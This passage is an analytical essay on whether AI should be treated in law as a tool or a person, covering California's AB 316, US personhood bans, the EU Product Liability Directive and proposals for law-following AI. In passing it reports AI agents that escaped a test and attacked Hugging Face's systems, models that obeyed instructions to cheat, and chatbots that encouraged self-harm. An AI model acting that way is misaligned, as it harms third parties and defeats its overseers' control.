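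Legislators have mostly preferred to leave AI among the tools and stop anyone from arguing otherwise.

### California bars an excuse

McNally and Inayatullah, planners for Hawaii's courts, expected manufacturers to argue one day that they owed nothing because a robot had reprogrammed itself since leaving the factory. California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a very similar argument. Any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

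The statute still allows a defendant to present any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason it should not be liable even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. The defendant can also offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

If Rosa sues the robot's maker in California, the maker can argue that she tripped over the rug before the robot touched her, or that her brother ignored an instruction to keep visitors out of the way. It can even argue that nobody could have expected the robot to learn to turn so fast, which comes close to the forbidden excuse. The maker may use the robot's learning as evidence that the company could not have foreseen the accident, but not as an excuse in itself.

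AB 316 removes an argument but creates no new duty, so a plaintiff who had to prove carelessness before 2026 still has to prove it. The hospital whose neural network missed an obvious heart attack could still answer a negligence claim by showing that it had chosen and tested the network carefully.

The argument would probably have failed anyway. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for legislators, *AB 316* (2025), acknowledges that there were no examples of defendants using it successfully. Its only example of an attempt is the Air Canada case, which is weak evidence because the case was Canadian and the airline's submission was vague.

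California's statute may become more useful as AI agents become more independent. Courts sometimes excuse someone whose carelessness made a harm possible if a third person then caused it deliberately. For instance, a shopkeeper who leaves a ladder outside may not have to pay for what a burglar steals from the flat upstairs. The statute prevents a company whose agent broke into a website from defending itself by comparing itself to the shopkeeper and the agent to the burglar.

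The word "entity" might still cause trouble. If it covered an AI, the robot's maker could ask the jury to assign 60% of the fault to the robot and so try to avoid $36,000 of Rosa's loss. A court would presumably read "entity" as meaning companies and similar bodies, because otherwise the maker could use the excuse to argue for a smaller share of the fault.

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, had opposed the bill because they feared courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain available. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, on cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". In such cases, though, a company is less likely to claim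 that its chatbot acted alone than to dispute causation or foreseeability, which the statute allows.

### Laws against AI persons

Several American states have tried to keep AI in the tool category by banning legal personhood for it. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, as well as in such things as land, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of a person other than an individual, so Utah has ruled out a status like a company's as well as one like a human being's.

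AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* recounts that Idaho's ban, the first, predates ChatGPT and that public discussion concerned environmentalism and animal rights. This explains why the bans group AI with weather. Idaho enacted its ban in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's governor signed a fourth in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts such bills in twelve states and finds that many share almost the same wording.

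The newer bills are about AI itself. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. Under one clause, no AI system may count as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings" (The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026)). The bill's definition of AI covers any system that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving, including one that follows fixed rules (*Ohio House Bill 469*). The bill had not advanced beyond a House committee by April 2026 (LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025)).

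Many sponsors say they want to stop companies from blaming their software. The sponsor of a bill that passed Oklahoma's House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). But a ban on personhood would hardly affect Rosa's claim. She already could not sue the robot, and she would still have to show why the maker, or her brother, should pay. AB 316 addresses the sponsors' worry more directly, without taking a position on what AI might become.

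Some of the newer bills would also stop an AI from holding corporate office, which could block the plan of putting a program in control of a limited liability company with no human members. Utah's ban doesn't obviously block that plan, since the legal person would be the company, not the program.

A legislature can decide who may own a house, but it can't decide whether a being is conscious. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Even if that estimate is too high, a statement that is true of every AI system in 2026 may not be true of every system in 2036.

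The Regulatory Review proposes either a sunset clause, under which a ban would expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reported a real change in the science. It overstates its case in claiming that the existing laws settle the question permanently, because any later legislature can repeal them. But legislators often leave old statutes in place, and courts have to apply them in the meantime. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), a group that seeks legal rights for animals, sued Utah on the ground that legislators had no right to dictate the courts' conclusions. Utah asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still pending in June 2026.

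### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a better reason to keep classifying AI as a tool than the sponsors of these bills do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge of them. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

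Much of their case depends on the difference between inventing a method and using it. After a laboratory builds a more capable model, someone has to turn it into a product, and a hospital, for example, has to test the product and reorganise its work before patients are helped or harmed. They expect this to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt.

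They also argue that safety depends on more than the model. A program asked to write a persuasive email can't always distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud. Making the model more restrictive would obstruct honest customers, so some protection has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters. They would give developers and the firms that deploy AI the main responsibility for accidents, with safety regulation where market incentives are too weak.

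This supports holding people responsible, and it doesn't require the claim that machines have no purposes, which caused so much difficulty in the philosophical argument. It also explains why unusual legal categories might do harm. A legislature that expects AI to be a powerful technology will start with inspections, liability and insurance, but one that expects it to behave like a new species may give a few companies special powers to contain it.

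The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against their prediction that people will stay in control. The agents escaped during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so the slow spread of products gave no protection. But the missed warnings and poor communication inside OpenAI were familiar failures. A regulator could require better monitoring without deciding whether the agents were tools, animals or something new. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against relying on market incentives than against treating AI as a normal technology.

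### Software as a product

The European Union still treats AI as an object but has shifted its focus from the user to the maker. A 1985 directive made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but lawyers disagreed about whether software by itself was a product. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 says that it is, and includes AI systems, whether a customer buys the software inside a robot or uses it over the internet. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

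If Rosa's accident happened in France with a robot sold under the new rules, she would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She would not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

In judging this, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This answers Matthias, who argued that nobody controls a machine that learns in use. The manufacturer chose to sell a robot that keeps learning, even though it may not control what the robot learns in a particular home.

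A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the cause was within its control. A company that keeps updating its robots therefore remains responsible for them.

The directive also helps people who can't afford years of argument between experts. Once Rosa has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

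- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The robot obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court will presume a defect once Rosa shows that one is likely. A similar presumption can help her prove that the defect caused her injury. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

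Even with these presumptions, judges have to decide how safe an AI product must be, and the directive only lists factors for them to consider. A patient might sue the maker of a neural network that missed his heart attack. The maker would say that the network finds 97% of heart attacks and that no product finds them all. The patient would say that he was entitled to expect it to recognise symptoms that any competent doctor would have recognised. He will probably lose if the judges look at the network's average performance, but he may win if they look at his own diagnosis.

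It also limits claims to human beings, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, or the loss of non-professional data. Ana therefore gets nothing for her $900 bicycle, and Hugging Face could not have claimed for its repairs. A manufacturer can also escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though a country may remove this defence. A manufacturer might argue that no test then known would have exposed a learned habit, but that argument would be hard to reconcile with the preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour.

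Rosa can't rely on the directive alone, because a directive generally creates rights against a private company only once a country has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so is also 9 December 2026. In a country that misses it, she would depend on the old rules and on how far judges could interpret them to fit the new ones.

In 2022 the European Commission made a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims against users of AI as well as its makers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A patient who thinks a hospital used its software carelessly therefore still depends on national law, which varies by country.

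American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to accept the defence that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Such a defence need not imply that an AI is anything like a person, because the company can rely on its own right to speak or on its customers' right to hear. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) disagrees, and says that these defences imply something very close to AI personhood.

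The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer over a careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product. A business that substantially modified or deliberately misused the system could also be liable. Developers could not use their terms of service to take these rights away. The proposal would go further than AB 316 because it would give victims grounds to sue as well as removing a defense.

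### Electronic persons

In 2017, the European Parliament considered a much larger change. A draft of its report, which Cofone quotes, argued that the more autonomous robots are, "the less they can be considered simple tools", and that this makes the ordinary rules on liability insufficient. The Parliament did not go on to declare robots to be persons, though Cofone writes as if it did. *Apples, oranges, robots* (Pagallo, 2018) quotes the resolution, which invited the Commission to consider several solutions, including giving the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

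In April 2018, a group of AI and robotics experts attacked the idea of electronic persons in an open letter, rejecting each of the models that might support it. They argued that treating a robot like a natural person would imply that it had human rights, and that companies and trusts were not suitable models because people always direct them. Pagallo notes that the Commission's plan for AI, published the same month, did not mention electronic persons. By 2020, the Parliament itself was saying that AI systems did not need legal personality.

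The best-known objection comes from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, since legal personhood is a set of rights and duties, and companies already have some of them. But they argue that it should not, because owners could use the robots to avoid paying, and no one could hold a robot to account if it violated someone's rights.

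Suppose a company rents out 1,000 care robots and makes each one a legal person with $20,000 in its account. Rosa wins her case against the robot that hit her and collects its $20,000, which leaves her $40,000 short. She can't collect the rest from the company or its other 999 robots, even though the company earns rent on all of them.

A legislature could close the gap by requiring enough insurance for each robot. Rosa would then get her $60,000 from the insurer, whether or not the law held the robot responsible. Britain already makes insurers pay the victims of self-driving cars without calling the cars persons. The draft report therefore moved too quickly from the claim that ordinary liability rules are insufficient to the conclusion that the robot should be responsible.

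Pagallo replies that critics confuse being an accountable agent in business with being a legal person, and that a system could be the first without being the second. Roman slaves were not persons in law, yet many traded using a *peculium*, a fund their master set aside for them. People who dealt with them could claim up to the value of the fund, and the master risked nothing more. Pagallo doesn't recommend copying Roman law, but he thinks whether such a status would work for AI is an empirical question, which governments could test in special zones like those Japan has used for robots.

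A fund suits contracts much better than accidents, because a limit on compensation is fair only to someone who could have decided not to take the risk. If Ana gave her shopping agent $500 and the shop could check the balance, the shop would know to ask her before starting to build a $900 bicycle. But Rosa never agreed to deal with the robot and had no chance to check its account before it turned round. Pagallo is therefore right to confine his argument to contracts and business.

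### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose giving AI agents duties without making them persons. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would do for a criminal or a corrupt official what human subordinates might refuse to do. The die-roll experiments, in which language models obeyed instructions to cheat far more often than people did, give some support to this worry.

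Since software loses nothing by breaking a duty, the proposal relies on developers to design it to comply. The duty would give developers a standard for training agents and regulators a standard for testing them, and the government could refuse to use agents that failed the test.

Training agents to follow the law would have been relevant in the Hugging Face case, where at least one agent had identified the legal problem but was not inclined to act on it. Training an agent never to hack would have defeated the purpose of OpenAI's test, but an agent trained to follow the law could have attacked the test programs, which it had permission to do, and left everyone else's computers alone.

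The law is often less clear than that. When Perplexity's Assistant entered a customer's Amazon account, one judge thought Perplexity was probably breaking the law, and three appeal judges then disagreed with her. An agent that refused every doubtful request would be of little use, but if it relied on its own reading of the law, it would be judging whether its own actions were legal. Agents that always obey the law would also obey bad laws, including those a government uses to persecute a minority. Rules for agents could avoid many of these cases by starting with a few serious crimes, such as killing people or breaking into computers.

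If the robot had legal duties, a court could say that it had moved less carefully than a competent human carer, even if everyone at the manufacturer had been careful. For Rosa to get any money, a legislature would also have to make the company pay for the robot's breaches, as an employer pays for an employee's. It could do that without giving the robot a bank account or any rights.

### Will the tool category stop making sense?

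Alexander and colleagues think that some future AI systems will not fit the object category, even with such additions. Their concern is coherence, by which they mean that the law should make sense as a whole, without contradictory or improvised rules. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Tracing what objects do back to subjects works best when the objects are predictable and under somebody's control.
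2. Some future AI systems will act so much like subjects that people will want to marry them, leave them money or set them free.
3. If such systems remain objects, courts will have to make more and more awkward exceptions, and different countries will make different ones.
4. For at least some of these systems, legal personhood may therefore be the more coherent choice.

Alexander and colleagues concede that the object category may be adequate for today's disputes over liability and copyright. They also distinguish legal persons that the law creates and can abolish, such as companies, from human beings, whom the law recognises but who exist independently of it. A river with legal rights is in the same group as companies, because the legal person is technically an organisation of people acting for the river. Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer that the law recognise suitably advanced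 AI systems as it does human beings, and doubt that a status like a company's would be a lasting solution. They think compromises such as Ning and Ding's three tiers would probably make matters worse.

The best reply challenges the third step. An exception is coherent if there is a good reason for it. In many places, people can already leave money in trust for a dog's care. A human trustee controls the money, and the dog remains property. Rosa's brother could use a similar arrangement to keep his robot running after he dies. A court could still refuse to let him marry the robot, however fond of it he was, because nobody had shown that it could consent.

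Conflicts between jurisdictions are harder to avoid. If one state let an AI system own a house and the system tried to sell it to a buyer in Utah, Utah's courts might not recognise the seller. Such conflicts give states a reason to agree with one another, but they could do so by all continuing to treat AI systems as legal objects.

The reply fails if a future system is conscious and can suffer. Its owner might be free to torment it for fun but go to prison for tormenting a dog. The system's status as an object wouldn't justify the difference, since dogs are legally objects too. A cruelty law might be enough for a system with a dog's mental life, but one that could also reason, plan its future and ask to stay alive would have a claim to more. The main reason to change its status would be that it could be wronged, and making the law more coherent would be a secondary benefit. Ohio's bill would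 make that case very difficult to bring, because it would require a court to assume that the system wasn't conscious.
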